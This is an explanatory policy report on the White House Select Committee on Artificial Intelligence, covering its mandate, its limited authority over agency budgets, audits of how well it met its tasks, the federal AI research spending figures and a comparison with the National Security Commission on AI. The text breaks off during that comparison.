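# Assessments of the White House Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence and Its Influence on Federal AI Policy

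## What is the Select Committee on AI, and what can it make agencies do?

The Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence is a group of senior US officials who coordinate the federal government's research on artificial intelligence (AI). The first Trump administration set it up in May 2018. Its members run agencies that fund or carry out AI research, but the committee funds none. It advises the White House, helps agencies plan together and issues the national plan for AI research.

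The committee is part of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a cabinet-level body established in 1993 through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies. The President formally chairs the NSTC, and its members include cabinet secretaries and the heads of agencies with large science programs. According to the first Trump White House, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) oversees the council's work in practice.

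OSTP is the President's science office. Blevins (2023) explained in *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, a Congressional Research Service report, that Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon had abolished the earlier White House science staff. The Senate must confirm its director, who is legally required to help review agencies' proposed research spending each year. The office is small, with about $8 million in funding for fiscal year 2026 and an estimated 33 full-time positions, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026).

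The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), a separate White House office, assembles the budget request that the President sends to Congress, so it can raise or cut the amount an agency wants to ask for.

### Members, chairs and duties

The White House announced the committee on May 10, 2018, at a summit with companies and universities. AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust* described it as a response to calls for a national AI strategy while China and other countries were spending billions on research. (An archived White House page gives June 2018 as the date of creation, but reports from the summit and later government audits agree on May.)

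In the committee's charter, the National Science and Technology Council gave seats to the heads of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the intelligence agencies' research arm. The under secretaries responsible for research at the Departments of Defense and Energy, and for standards and technology at Commerce, also got seats. OMB, OSTP and the National Security Council sent representatives. FedScoop's *White House announces creation of Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* quoted the administration's description of the group as "the most senior R&D [research and development] officials" in government. Several members could redirect their own agencies' programs without asking the committee.

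OSTP, NSF and DARPA co-chaired the committee at first. That had changed by September 2025, when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, surveyed ten federal AI oversight and advisory groups. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists the co-chairs as the OSTP director and a representative of the Department of Commerce, NSF or the Department of Energy, with those three agencies rotating annually.

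GAO listed these duties for the Select Committee:

- advising the White House on AI research priorities that cross agency lines, and improving the coordination of federal AI efforts
- helping departments and agencies to coordinate and communicate about AI research
- identifying priority areas of AI research for NSTC and recommending options for the administration's research priorities
- encouraging agency programs in research, demonstration, education and workforce training
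- finding opportunities to work with universities, industry, civil society and foreign allies.

### The bodies around it

Officials at this level do not draft plans or compile spending tables themselves. Other bodies, one of them older than the committee, do most of that work.

| Body | Origin | Connection to the Select Committee |
|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee on Machine Learning and AI | NSTC's Committee on Technology, May 2016 | Carries out the Select Committee's work, but reports to the Committee on Technology |
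| AI R&D Interagency Working Group | July 2018, within the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) program | Coordinates research across 32 agencies and reports their AI investments |
| National AI Initiative Office | January 2021, within OSTP | Gives the Select Committee technical and administrative support |
| National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) | April 2022, outside experts | Advises the President and the Initiative Office |

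The working group supports tasks from both the Select Committee and the subcommittee, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023). Much of the content of a document with the Select Committee's name on it may therefore come from officials who answer to someone else. By October 2026, NITRD was calling the working group by a new name, the Super Intelligence R&D Interagency Working Group.

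### Advice and orders

Under its 2018 charter, the committee's purpose is to "advise and assist" the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). Its functions are to facilitate, identify, recommend, encourage and coordinate, and none of them lets it order an agency to start a program, end one or spend a given sum. Under NSTC's general charter, which covers all its main committees, co-chairs recommend action on major research issues to the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, who decides whether to approve it. The director also co-chairs the Select Committee.

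The Select Committee's nearest thing to a power to command agencies came from *Executive Order 13859* (2019), which President Trump signed in February 2019. The order launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide program to promote AI research and use, and made the Select Committee its coordinator. It also let the committee's co-chairs determine which agencies were "implementing agencies", which took on duties the President had set in the order.

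### Where the committee can act in the budget

Agencies draft their budget requests for federal research, OMB decides what goes into the President's request, and Congress then appropriates the money. Congress can ignore what the President asked for. Representative Foushee noted in a letter on research funding that House and Senate appropriators had rejected the President's "drastic cuts" to science agencies. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked for $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion less than Congress had enacted for 2026, and Congress could reject that request too.

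The Select Committee's best opportunity to influence agencies comes before they start drafting, when it can advise on which AI research deserves priority. However, the memo that tells agency heads the research priorities comes from OMB and OSTP. Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reported that the OMB and OSTP directors issued the memo for fiscal year 2027, which put AI and quantum computing at the top. The committee may well contribute ideas to such a memo through its co-chair, but OMB and OSTP would issue it even without the committee.

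The committee can propose an AI budget that spans several agencies while OMB prepares the President's budget request. It cannot make OMB accept the proposal, and it has no authority to move money between agencies. After the request goes to Congress, the committee's role is to report on spending.

The 2019 executive order did not change this sequence. It directed heads of research agencies to treat AI as a priority in their budget proposals and to budget an amount "appropriate for this prioritization", but it did not specify a figure. Agencies had to send their plans, and later their estimates of AI spending by program, to the OMB and OSTP directors through NITRD, not to the Select Committee. The order's closing clauses preserved OMB's budgetary functions and made the order subject to the availability of appropriations.

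### What the 2019 executive order required of it

The order gave the Select Committee a few tasks besides general coordination. Most were shared, and most were due within six months.

| Task | Working with | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate what keeps researchers from using federal data and models for AI | OMB | 90 days (May 12, 2019) |
| Recommend how federal education policy should take account of AI | NSTC's Committee on STEM Education, as recipient | 90 days (May 12, 2019) |
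| Help update guidance for agencies' inventories of data and source code | OMB, which led | 120 days (June 11, 2019) |
| Report to the President on better use of cloud computing in federally funded AI research | General Services Administration | 180 days (August 10, 2019) |
| Supply technical expertise on government technology and on the workforce | Two White House councils | No date |

The Commerce Department also had to consult the committee, "as needed", on a plan for technical standards. Under one reporting requirement, agencies that award educational grants had to tell the committee's co-chairs each year how they would give AI priority in fellowship and service programs.

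These tasks consist of inquiry and advice, so even if the committee had completed them all on time, no agency would have had to change anything unless OMB turned the advice into guidance. The order does not call for an update to the national research plan. Few of these tasks were still in effect by 2025. Only one of the current requirements that GAO grouped under OSTP mentions the Select Committee. It requires the committee to advise the National Council for the American Worker, which OSTP told GAO no longer exists.

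### What the Initiative Act requires

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021, gave the coordination of federal AI research a statutory basis. Blevins observed that White House science boards without one tended not to last, because new Presidents often disbanded them. Section 5103 of the Act (15 U.S.C. § 9413) requires the OSTP director to "establish or designate" an Interagency Committee through the NSTC.

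The section does not mention the Select Committee by name. The match is nonetheless close. The Act prescribes the same co-chairs and the same annual rotation that GAO later described for the Select Committee, and it tells the Initiative Office to support the Interagency Committee, which is the service GAO found the office providing to the Select Committee. The sensible reading is that the Select Committee fills the role. A President could presumably rename or replace it, but would still need a committee that does these things:

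- coordinate federal AI research, education and workforce training under the Initiative
- develop a strategic plan for AI by January 1, 2023, and update it at least every three years
- propose to OMB each year a coordinated budget for the Initiative across agencies, meant to keep the balance of funding sufficient for its goals
- take account of advice from NAIAC, universities, states and industry
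- report each year to 15 committees of Congress, within 90 days of the President's budget request, on the Initiative's budget for that year and the year before.

Two of these go well beyond the 2019 order. The budget duty gives the committee a formal place in the sequence described above, but the committee can only "propose," and section 5103 does not require OMB to agree. The strategic plan has to contain "goals, priorities, and metrics" for guiding and evaluating what agencies do, in areas that range from long-term research funding to safety, data sets and computing facilities. Congress also asked NAIAC to review progress against those metrics, but the law does not require agencies to meet them.

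The first of the three national plans came out in 2016, before the Select Committee existed. The second, an update, came out in June 2019. Castro (2019) welcomed it that month on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, in *Updated R&D Strategic Plan Strengthens Federal Commitment to AI*. The third came out in May 2023 and is the only one published since the Act. The three years after its release ended in May 2026.

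### Does the committee still exist?

The Select Committee still existed on paper in September 2025. GAO's report of September 9 is the latest dated description of it, and OSTP had given GAO written comments on the findings. GAO worked largely from laws, charters and websites, so its entry is good evidence that the committee had not been dissolved but weak evidence that it was still meeting. There is no public sign of a later meeting or a new charter.

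The Select Committee continued through earlier changes of government, and the Biden White House kept it as one of two special committees of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC). In August 2026, the White House's online description of the council, *National Science and Technology Council*, listed AI among the council's subjects but named none of its committees, so it does not show whether the second Trump administration had kept the Select Committee.

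Recent AI policy has come mainly through OSTP and newer bodies. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), OSTP led the work on the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main AI strategy, which recommends that OSTP also lead a new edition of the strategic plan. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* records that NITRD had already asked the public in April 2025, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite the 2023 edition. No new edition seems to have appeared. In October 2026 President Trump announced another group, the "Super Intelligence Force". *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) named its leaders as the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, neither of whom co-chairs the Select Committee.

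The Select Committee may get a new mandate, since the House Science Committee said at a January 2026 hearing that it would consider reauthorizing the Initiative Act. The only witness was Michael Kratsios, who spoke for OSTP at the 2018 summit and later co-chaired the Select Committee. He has directed OSTP since March 2025, so under the Act he co-chairs whichever committee does this work.

### Three questions about influence

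It is easy to credit the Select Committee with something it did not cause, because many bodies are involved and others make the funding decisions. Anyone who claims that it influenced policy has to answer three questions.

1. **Did the committee produce the work?** The 2016 plan fails here because of its date. The AI Action Plan is OSTP's, and the yearly priorities memo belongs to OSTP and OMB together.
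2. **Did agencies use it?** A plan can be complete, punctual and unread. Use would leave traces, such as a budget request built around the plan's priorities or a call for research proposals that follows them.
3. **Did agencies act differently because of it?** This is the hardest to show. NSF was already putting more than $100 million a year into university AI research when the committee began, by its own account in 2018. If it went on funding the same kind of work and cited the plan while doing so, the citation would prove use but no change of course. Even a real increase could have come from the President's order, from OMB or from Congress.

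## Did the committee deliver what it was asked to, and did it work openly?

The Select Committee did some of the work the 2019 executive order assigned it, but it finished one report more than a year late, and nobody told the agencies it had chosen for new duties that they had been chosen. It took public comments on its research plan but deliberated in private. No outsider seems to have reviewed its work as a whole. The best evidence comes from a 2022 Stanford study and a 2023 GAO audit, which were both mainly about how well federal agencies had carried out AI policy.

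### The Stanford count

In *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho examined the 2019 order, a December 2020 executive order on agencies' own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They identified 45 requirements in the three documents and used public records up to November 23, 2022, to mark each as implemented, not implemented or unknown.

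They could confirm only about a quarter of the requirements. Their text gives the total as 11 of 45, but their counts for the three documents add up to 12, which matches their figure of 27 percent. Nine of these come from the 2019 order, which had 23 requirements. If 12 is right, the other two documents account for three out of 22. The summary on Stanford HAI's website gives the share of all requirements as "less than 40%", which is true but makes the overall result look better than it was. The share for the 2019 order alone was 39 percent.

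The order that the Select Committee coordinated therefore has the best record of the three documents. The committee deserves little credit for this, because the order came almost two years before the other two, so agencies had more time to act on it.

The low total is also weaker evidence of failure than it looks. "Unknown" meant that the researchers found no public proof either way, and an agency could have done the work without publishing anything. GAO's later audit gives some idea of how much this matters:

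- **Inventories of AI uses.** Lawrence, Cui and Ho, who searched across more than 200 agencies, found that roughly half or more had not filed the required list of their AI uses. GAO looked at 23 large civilian agencies a year later and could question them directly. Twenty had prepared a list, and the other three reported no uses.
- **Plans for regulating AI.** The Stanford researchers found that 88 percent of the agencies they examined had not provided a plan identifying their authority to regulate AI. In GAO's group, 16 agencies said they had no such authority, so they considered the requirement inapplicable. Some of the 88 percent may have been in the same position.

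Most of the missed items belonged to bodies other than the Select Committee. The researchers blamed a "leadership vacuum" and a shortage of capacity, both in agencies and nationally. That diagnosis could apply to OMB, OSTP and individual agencies as well as the committee, and the count of missed items doesn't show how much each was responsible.

The authors had ties to NSCAI and to NAIAC, of which Ho was a member. These ties matter little for the count, which anyone can check against public records, but more for the conclusion about leadership, since NAIAC later called for more leadership.

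### The committee's own tasks

The committee was most clearly late with its report on cloud computing for federally funded AI research, which it delivered more than 15 months after the August 2019 deadline. The delay disrupted no agency's program, because the report was advice to the President, but he had expected that advice to take six months.

The Commerce Department did better with its plan for AI technical standards, on which the order required it to consult the committee. According to GAO, Commerce published the plan on August 9, 2019, after holding discussions with Select Committee members and a workshop for more than 400 people from government and the private sector. GAO marked the consultation as implemented. Commerce drafted the plan, and GAO's account does not show what the committee's members contributed.

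OMB shared or led the committee's two tasks on federal data, so we could not tell from a missed deadline on either task which body was responsible.

### The agencies that did not know

One of the committee's tasks affected agencies directly, since its co-chairs chose which ones would be "implementing agencies". FedScoop's *OSTP, GAO still differ on informing agencies of implementing status on AI* described six responsibilities that came with the label, including promoting sustained investment in AI research.

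OSTP told GAO that 14 of the 23 agencies in the 2023 audit were implementing agencies. The list included research agencies such as NSF and the Department of Energy, but also the Departments of Agriculture, Education and the Treasury. OSTP had never communicated the list. Its officials said that agencies with members on the Select Committee were implementing agencies and should have known it.

One agency told GAO that it was "likely" an implementing agency, another said that it "appears to be" one, and two more said they did not know whether they were. GAO rated the task "partially implemented", which appears to be the most direct grade any outside body has given the committee's work.

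If, as OSTP explained, every agency with a seat on the committee got the label, the co-chairs may have relied on membership and used little judgment about which agencies the order should cover.

It is harder to say what harm the silence did. Implementing agencies with authority to regulate uses of AI had to send OMB a plan for following its November 2020 memo on AI regulation. GAO identified six such agencies. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Justice had written plans, and four others had not:

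| Department | Reason it gave GAO for having no plan |
|---|---|
| Agriculture | Its AI work was largely internal and took place in research settings |
| Homeland Security | It had created a working group to address the requirement |
| Interior | It lacked resources |
| Transportation | Its plan was still under review by other agencies |

None of these reasons involves confusion about the department's status. GAO showed that the committee's choice had left agencies unsure of their duties, but not that this uncertainty caused any particular plan to be missing.

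### The dispute between GAO and OSTP

GAO recommended that the OSTP director send agencies a list of those that had to follow the memo, but OSTP refused. According to GAO's *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024), a letter to the director that August, OSTP's reason was that the 2019 order has OSTP and the Select Committee determine which agencies are implementing agencies but does not require anyone to tell those agencies.

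OSTP has a point about the order's text, because GAO relied on its own standards for internal control in government, which call for effective communication, and not on a clause in the order. But OSTP's answer is hard to defend as a matter of management, because the label's only purpose was to give agencies duties, and agencies can't be expected to carry out duties they don't know about.

The refusal was also unusual. The letter covered eight priority recommendations to OSTP, and this was the only one OSTP rejected outright. GAO later reported that OSTP had carried out every recommendation GAO made to it in fiscal year 2020.

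GAO took the recommendation off its priority list in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), sent that June to OSTP's new director, Michael Kratsios, but maintained that OSTP should still act on it. By July 2025, according to GAO, agencies had implemented four of the 35 recommendations in the 2023 audit, none of which was addressed to OSTP.

GAO directed its criticism at OSTP throughout, although it noted in its audit that the order gave the job to the Select Committee. The distinction may have made little practical difference, since the OSTP director co-chairs the committee, but a reader who looks only for criticism of "the Select Committee" will miss the main example.

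### What GAO has not examined

GAO does not seem to have audited the Select Committee itself. Its 2023 audit was about agencies' own use of AI and covered only a small part of the committee's business. GAO left out the Department of Defense, which has some of the committee's most senior members, because it had recently audited that department separately. The inventories at the center of the audit were also supposed to exclude most research and development, which the committee mainly exists to coordinate.

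GAO's 2025 review listed 94 current AI requirements with government-wide effects, but it did not assess whether any of the ten groups it described had done its job. Officials from OSTP and OMB declined to meet the auditors, and OSTP responded only in writing, though its officials had explained to GAO two years earlier how the list of implementing agencies worked.

GAO has audited the work of other NSTC groups, and its findings suggest what a review of this committee might look for. In 2021, it examined NSTC's strategic plan for high-performance computing and recommended progress reports and performance measures. In 2024, GAO found that NSTC had published a progress report that June and that OSTP planned to issue one every three years, but there were still no performance measures. GAO also found that the 2022 national strategy for advanced manufacturing set goals without specifying what information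 would show whether agencies had met them.

We guess that an audit of the Select Committee would find some of the same problems, since the same office oversees all of these groups. The computing case also suggests that an audit can lead NSTC to publish more about its work.

### The 2018 petition for openness

Complaints about secrecy began within weeks of the committee's creation. In July 2018, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), scientific societies and nearly 100 experts petitioned OSTP to give the public a say in the committee's work. They objected to the government making AI policy in private. EPIC, an advocacy group, later sued over secrecy at NSCAI.

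A petition was probably the best option available. Federal law generally requires advisory committees with outside members to hold open meetings, but it exempts groups made up entirely of federal officials, such as the Select Committee.

In September 2018, the government asked for public comments on updating the 2016 research plan. Pressure from the petitioners may well have helped, but the evidence for this is mostly the timing. An agency revising a national plan has its own reasons to consult researchers and companies, as NITRD did again in 2025. Without some record of OSTP's reasoning, we can't say that the petition caused the 2018 request, or even that it made it come sooner.

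The request also addressed only part of the complaint. The public could comment on one document but could not attend the committee's meetings or see how it weighed their comments. The unannounced list of implementing agencies suggests that the committee continued to work privately, keeping information from other parts of the government as well as the public.

### What NAIAC and Congress have said

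NAIAC's first annual report, in May 2023, set the objective of improving how the White House and the rest of the government lead, coordinate and fund work on AI. GAO cited this objective to support its finding about the implementing agencies.

The criticism is fairly serious because the Select Committee had by then been coordinating federal AI work for five years. But the objective concerns the whole White House. NAIAC saw money and staff as part of the problem, and the committee controls neither. Better coordination by its members would not have increased the budgets of the offices that support them.

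Members of Congress have said little in public about how well the committee performs. The most relevant recent oversight request concerns AI laws and regulations, not the bodies that coordinate research. Route Fifty's *Republican lawmakers ask GAO to review current AI regulatory landscape* (2026) reported that leaders of the House Science Committee had asked GAO for a "comprehensive review" of AI regulation at the state and federal levels. According to MeriTalk, the lawmakers cited the first Trump administration's 2019 instruction to reduce barriers to the use of AI. That instruction led to the OMB memo under which four departments had failed to produce plans, so GAO may reexamine who had to follow the memo.

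The same House committee had a chance to ask about coordination at its January 2026 hearing. The only witness was Kratsios, who co-chaired the Select Committee as OSTP director, so members heard from no outsider who could assess the Select Committee's record.

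## Did its strategic plans shape agency budgets and research priorities?

The Select Committee's plans gave agencies a common set of headings for AI research, but there is little sign that the plans changed how much money agencies requested or which projects they funded. Federal spending on AI research grew after the 2019 plan. Congress, White House priorities and changes in what agencies count as AI could each account for the growth, and no outside study seems to have separated their effects from those of the plans.

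### What the plans contain

The 2016 plan, which predates the committee, had seven strategies. The committee added one in 2019 and another in 2023, which makes nine:

1. Make long-term investments in AI research.
2. Develop methods for people and AI to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and social implications of AI.
4. Ensure the safety and security of AI systems.
5. Develop shared public datasets and environments for training and testing.
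6. Measure and evaluate AI through standards and benchmarks.
7. Better understand what workforce AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between government and the private sector (added in 2019).
9. Establish a "principled and coordinated approach" to international research (added in 2023).

In the 2023 edition, the National Science and Technology Council reaffirmed the eight strategies from 2019 and reused text from both earlier plans. The government had received more than 60 public comments in 2022, many of which endorsed the existing approach. Most of the new material was added under the old headings, including passages on generative AI (systems that produce text or images) and its risks.

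The strategies are numbered, but none of the three plans seems to rank them, assign them to lead agencies or attach sums of money to them. The headings are also very broad. In the 2023 plan, the first strategy alone had ten lines of work, including robots, computer chips and energy-efficient computing, so an agency could fit almost any AI project into the plan without changing the project. The chapter on evaluating what agencies did with the plan is one page long.

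Agency staff wrote most of the 2023 edition of the plan. The writing team had 27 members, ten of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and included none of the committee's four chairs. Where an agency's research matches the plan, the plan may describe what the agency was already doing.

### How the government counts AI research

To meet the 2019 executive order's reporting requirement, NITRD created a budget category for AI, starting with the request for fiscal year 2020. It also began to track AI work that agencies reported in other categories and aligned all of this reporting with the strategies in the committee's 2019 plan. This is probably the plan's clearest effect on the budget process, although it affected reporting rather than budget decisions.

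"Core" AI is research mainly about AI, such as general methods for machine learning or computer vision. The AI "crosscut" covers AI work within research mainly about something else, such as robots, cybersecurity or managing large datasets.

Deciding what counts as core AI takes judgment. A chip optimized for neural networks counts, but general research on brain-inspired computing falls under another heading. An agency can therefore raise its core AI total by reclassifying a project, without doing any new research.

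### The spending figures

The table shows core AI research across the agencies that report to NITRD. The figures reported in 2026 come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). The 2024 request comes from Petersen's *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence*, and the rest come from NITRD's earlier count.

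| Fiscal year | Stage | Core AI ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Actual | 1,914 |
| 2024 | Request | About 1,900 |
| 2024 | Enacted, as first reported | 1,789 |
| 2024 | Actual, as reported in 2026 | 2,237 |
| 2025 | Request | 1,955 |
| 2025 | Estimate based on enacted appropriations, as reported in 2026 | 2,357 |
| 2026 | Request, as reported in 2026 | 1,834 |

The crosscut adds substantially to these sums, bringing the total to $3.1 billion for 2023, $3.3 billion in the 2025 request and $2.8 billion in the 2026 request.

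The count of AI spending is unstable. The later report's figure for core AI spending in 2024 was a quarter higher than the first report's. Supplemental funding, which the first figure left out, accounts for less than a fifth of the difference. Agencies may have moved money into AI during the year, or they may have counted more of their existing work as AI.

Individual agencies' figures changed even more. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* put NSF's core AI funding for 2024 at $400 million, but the later count put it at $550 million. The Department of Energy requested $187 million for core AI in 2025, but its later estimate for that year was $401 million.

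Funding for the National AI Research Institutes, a group of NSF-led research centers, fell from $118.5 million in 2023 to $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD. The timing of multi-year grants may explain some of that drop.

### How fast did spending grow?

The first count, for the fiscal 2020 request, was $973 million. A federal progress report covering 2020 to 2024 gives $1.9 billion for core AI. Petersen identified the $1.9 billion as the fiscal 2024 request, which would mean spending grew by about 18 percent a year over four annual increases. If there were five increases, the rate would be about 14 percent.

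Neither rate is reliable, because the categories do not match. NITRD described its first count as covering nondefense research, and the count appears to have included the crosscut. The later core figure includes defense research and leaves out the crosscut. The fiscal 2025 request, which is five budgets after the first count, shows how much this matters:

| What the 2025 figure includes | 2025 request ($ millions) | Annual growth from $973 million |
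|---|---|---|
| Core AI, without defense | About 1,407 | 8% |
| Core AI, with defense | 1,955 | 15% |
| Core AI and crosscut, with defense | 3,316 | 28% |

A matching figure would include the crosscut but leave out defense, so the true rate probably lies somewhere between 8 and 28 percent.

Federal funding for AI research probably grew faster than funding for computing research as a whole, but the lead could be small. Federal Budget IQ calculated that computing research, including AI, grew by 6 percent a year from fiscal 2021 to 2025. The rate is about 7 percent if the period is counted as four annual increases instead of five. In the newer figures, core AI grew by 5 percent between 2024 and 2025, and all computing research grew by 4 percent.

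### Could the plans have caused the growth?

The committee's 2023 plan reported a "notable increase" in federal AI research since the 2019 edition, and gave the Department of Energy's work on fusion and the COVID-19 virus as examples. This is evidence that spending rose, but it does not show that the 2019 edition caused the increase.

Congress had its own reasons to support AI. The 2023 plan itself cites the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 and the spending law for 2023 as signs that Congress backed more research. The *US AI Policy Report Card* (2022), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, counted 130 AI bills in the 117th Congress.

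The White House also set priorities without waiting for the committee. Before the 2023 plan came out, OMB and OSTP told agencies to prioritize trustworthy AI in their fiscal 2024 budgets, and the plan cites their memo. In September 2025 they again told agencies to focus on AI, Axios reported, when the administration wanted to rewrite the committee's latest plan.

The Stanford researchers marked the duty to prioritize AI research as met, partly because of the committee's own publications. Those publications are good evidence that the government had declared AI a priority, but not independent evidence that agencies moved money.

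The other is the federal progress report for 2020 to 2024. According to Petersen, it gives examples of agencies' work under each of the nine strategies in the 2023 plan. The ninth strategy was added in May 2023, so it could not have prompted international research that began earlier. Sorting projects this way shows that they fit the plan, which is easy when the headings are so broad.

### What happened in the fiscal 2026 request

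The fiscal 2026 budget request is a better test, because the committee's 2023 plan was still current when the President proposed large cuts. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the request was 22 percent below the 2025 estimate for core AI and 33 percent below it for all computing research. The Congressional Research Service calculated a cut of only 6 percent for federal research and development as a whole.

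The budget request that the administration sent to Congress on May 2, 2025, protected AI somewhat compared with other computing research, most clearly at NSF. It proposed cutting NSF's core AI funding by a quarter and the rest of its computing research by about 70 percent. The committee's plan was probably not the reason, since three days earlier the administration had asked the public how to rewrite it.

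In the supplement, the council instead tied the AI request to the AI Action Plan, which came out in July 2025, more than two months after the request. The plan therefore cannot have caused the request. More likely, both followed from what the White House already wanted. The same could be true of earlier budgets that officials linked to the Select Committee's plans.

The supplement's six focus areas for AI research closely match six of the 2023 plan's nine strategies, and some of the wording is nearly identical. Both call for work on "foundational AI capabilities such as perception, representation, learning". Of the other three strategies, workforce training appears under a separate budget category, international work appears under partnerships, and ethical, legal and social implications have no focus area of their own. Officials seem to have found the plan's headings useful even while the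 administration was changing the policy.

The supplement also came too late to inform Congress's decisions on 2026 appropriations. It serves as the annual report that the Initiative Act requires within 90 days of the budget request, but the council issued it in May 2026, a year after the request. By then Congress had already enacted the appropriations, including about $8.8 billion for NSF. Actual AI spending for 2026 may therefore be well above the request.

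A budget request that cited one of the Select Committee's plans would be good evidence that an agency had used it, but none of the outside reviews discussed below identifies one. NIST's 2027 request provides an example involving a different plan. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, NIST asked for $16 million more for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced AI models, "as outlined by the President's AI Action Plan". NIST's total request was 54 percent below what Congress had enacted for 2026.

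### What think tanks said about the plans

Most of these reviews were advice for the next edition, and they focused more on gaps in the plan than on how agencies had used it.

The Center for Data Innovation, an affiliate of ITIF, was mainly concerned with funding in its comments published in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). The center acknowledged that the plan "is not a budget proposal" but wanted it used to press Congress on underinvestment. The center said NSF was spending $122 million a year on core AI research and in 2017 had rejected, for lack of budget, $174 million in proposals that the agency had rated competitive or highly competitive. If those figures are right, NSF's AI research was limited more by its budget than by a lack of guidance on what to study.

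The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research group, made a similar point about the next edition in its *RFI Response* (2022). Most of its 15 recommendations would need additional resources. CSET said that agencies should reallocate money or request more, and that OSTP would have to work with OMB to secure it. That is realistic because the committee has no money of its own.

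CSET also urged caution about pursuing "general purpose" or "human-like" AI, and asked that the plan address large language models. The 2023 plan discusses these models but keeps general-purpose AI as a research goal. CSET may have influenced the new text, though a plan written in 2023 would probably have mentioned large language models anyway.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, was more concerned with results. Its *Strategies to Improve the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*, written before the plan's 2023 edition, describes "a scarcity of efforts" to track how agencies spent AI research money and what it achieved. CEI wanted to know whether some areas of AI research produced better results than others, and whether some agencies and universities used grants more effectively. NITRD's tables record only how much agencies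 spend and in which category, so neither question can be answered from them.

CEI also doubted that any national strategy could do much to improve AI innovation across the economy, because the technology is spread over so many sectors and changes so quickly. The size of private investment supports that doubt. *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), put US private investment in AI at $109.1 billion in 2024. Federal funding for core AI research that year was about 2 percent of that amount.

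CNAS nonetheless argued that private money was insufficient because companies neglect research without a clear commercial payoff. It wanted federal funding to go to areas such as AI reliability, evaluation methods and computing access for university researchers. On this view, a small federal budget can still matter if agencies fill the right gaps, which requires a plan that sets priorities.

ITIF's 2022 report card is less useful for judging the plans. It rated nine areas of national policy, from research and workforce to trade and intellectual property, on a scale from failing to surpassing expectations. A rating for research support would reflect the work of Congress and every funding agency, so it would not measure how well the committee's plan worked.

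The most favorable judgment came from Castro on the day the 2019 update appeared. He expected the update to keep federal research focused on the most important advances, and called it guidance that funding agencies "will use". His organization does not seem to have tested that prediction since. In May 2025 his colleague Omaar wrote in *Comments to the Office of Science and Technology Policy* that the plan had "always reflected the priorities of the administration". If so, the plans mostly recorded what each White House wanted, even though the list of strategies barely changed.

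### The replacement that has not appeared

NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of a 2025 National Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked how the government could rewrite "the previous administration's" plan to secure US dominance in AI. The new edition was to cover the next three to five years. NITRD received 333 relevant responses by the May 29, 2025 deadline, more than five times as many as for the 2023 edition. Two months later, the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended publishing a new plan.

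The new research plan does not seem to have come out. Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) reviewed all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations as of August 27, 2026. It found seven complete, 54 partly implemented and nine in progress, and could not verify the other 33 from public records. It listed no new research plan among the results. A week earlier, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP "still owes" an AI plan, probably this one.

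The White House has continued to set research priorities. In July 2026, it pledged $5 billion for AI in government-backed scientific research, while overall federal research funding was set to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). A separate memorandum sets the research priorities that agencies are to follow in their fiscal 2028 budgets, according to the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026).

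## How did its influence compare with that of the National Security Commission on AI and other bodies?

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) has a much clearer record of turning advice into law than the Select Committee. Congress put more than a dozen of NSCAI's proposals into one defense act. But the government rejected or ignored the commission's largest requests. The commission closed in October 2021, while the Select Committee continued.

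### Two different kinds of body

Congress created NSCAI in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense.

| | Select Committee | NSCAI |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Coordinate federal AI research | Recommend how to advance AI for national security and defense |
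| Members | Senior federal officials | 15 people, mostly from companies, universities and research institutes, nominated by Congress and the executive branch |
| Lifespan | From May 2018 | 2018 to October 2021 |
| Audience | The White House, with annual reports to Congress since the Initiative Act | The President and Congress |
| Main product | National plans for AI research | Recommendations, with draft laws and executive orders |

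Audience is probably the most important difference between the Select Committee and NSCAI. The Select Committee advises the White House, which can set the advice aside without telling anyone. NSCAI could also take its case to the lawmakers who had requested its work. In NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners wrote that they had drafted legislative text and executive orders to help the government act quickly. A sympathetic member of Congress could introduce the legislative text nearly unchanged.

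NSCAI also published recommendations as it went along. It released the first set in March 2020, when Congress was considering spending for fiscal 2021.

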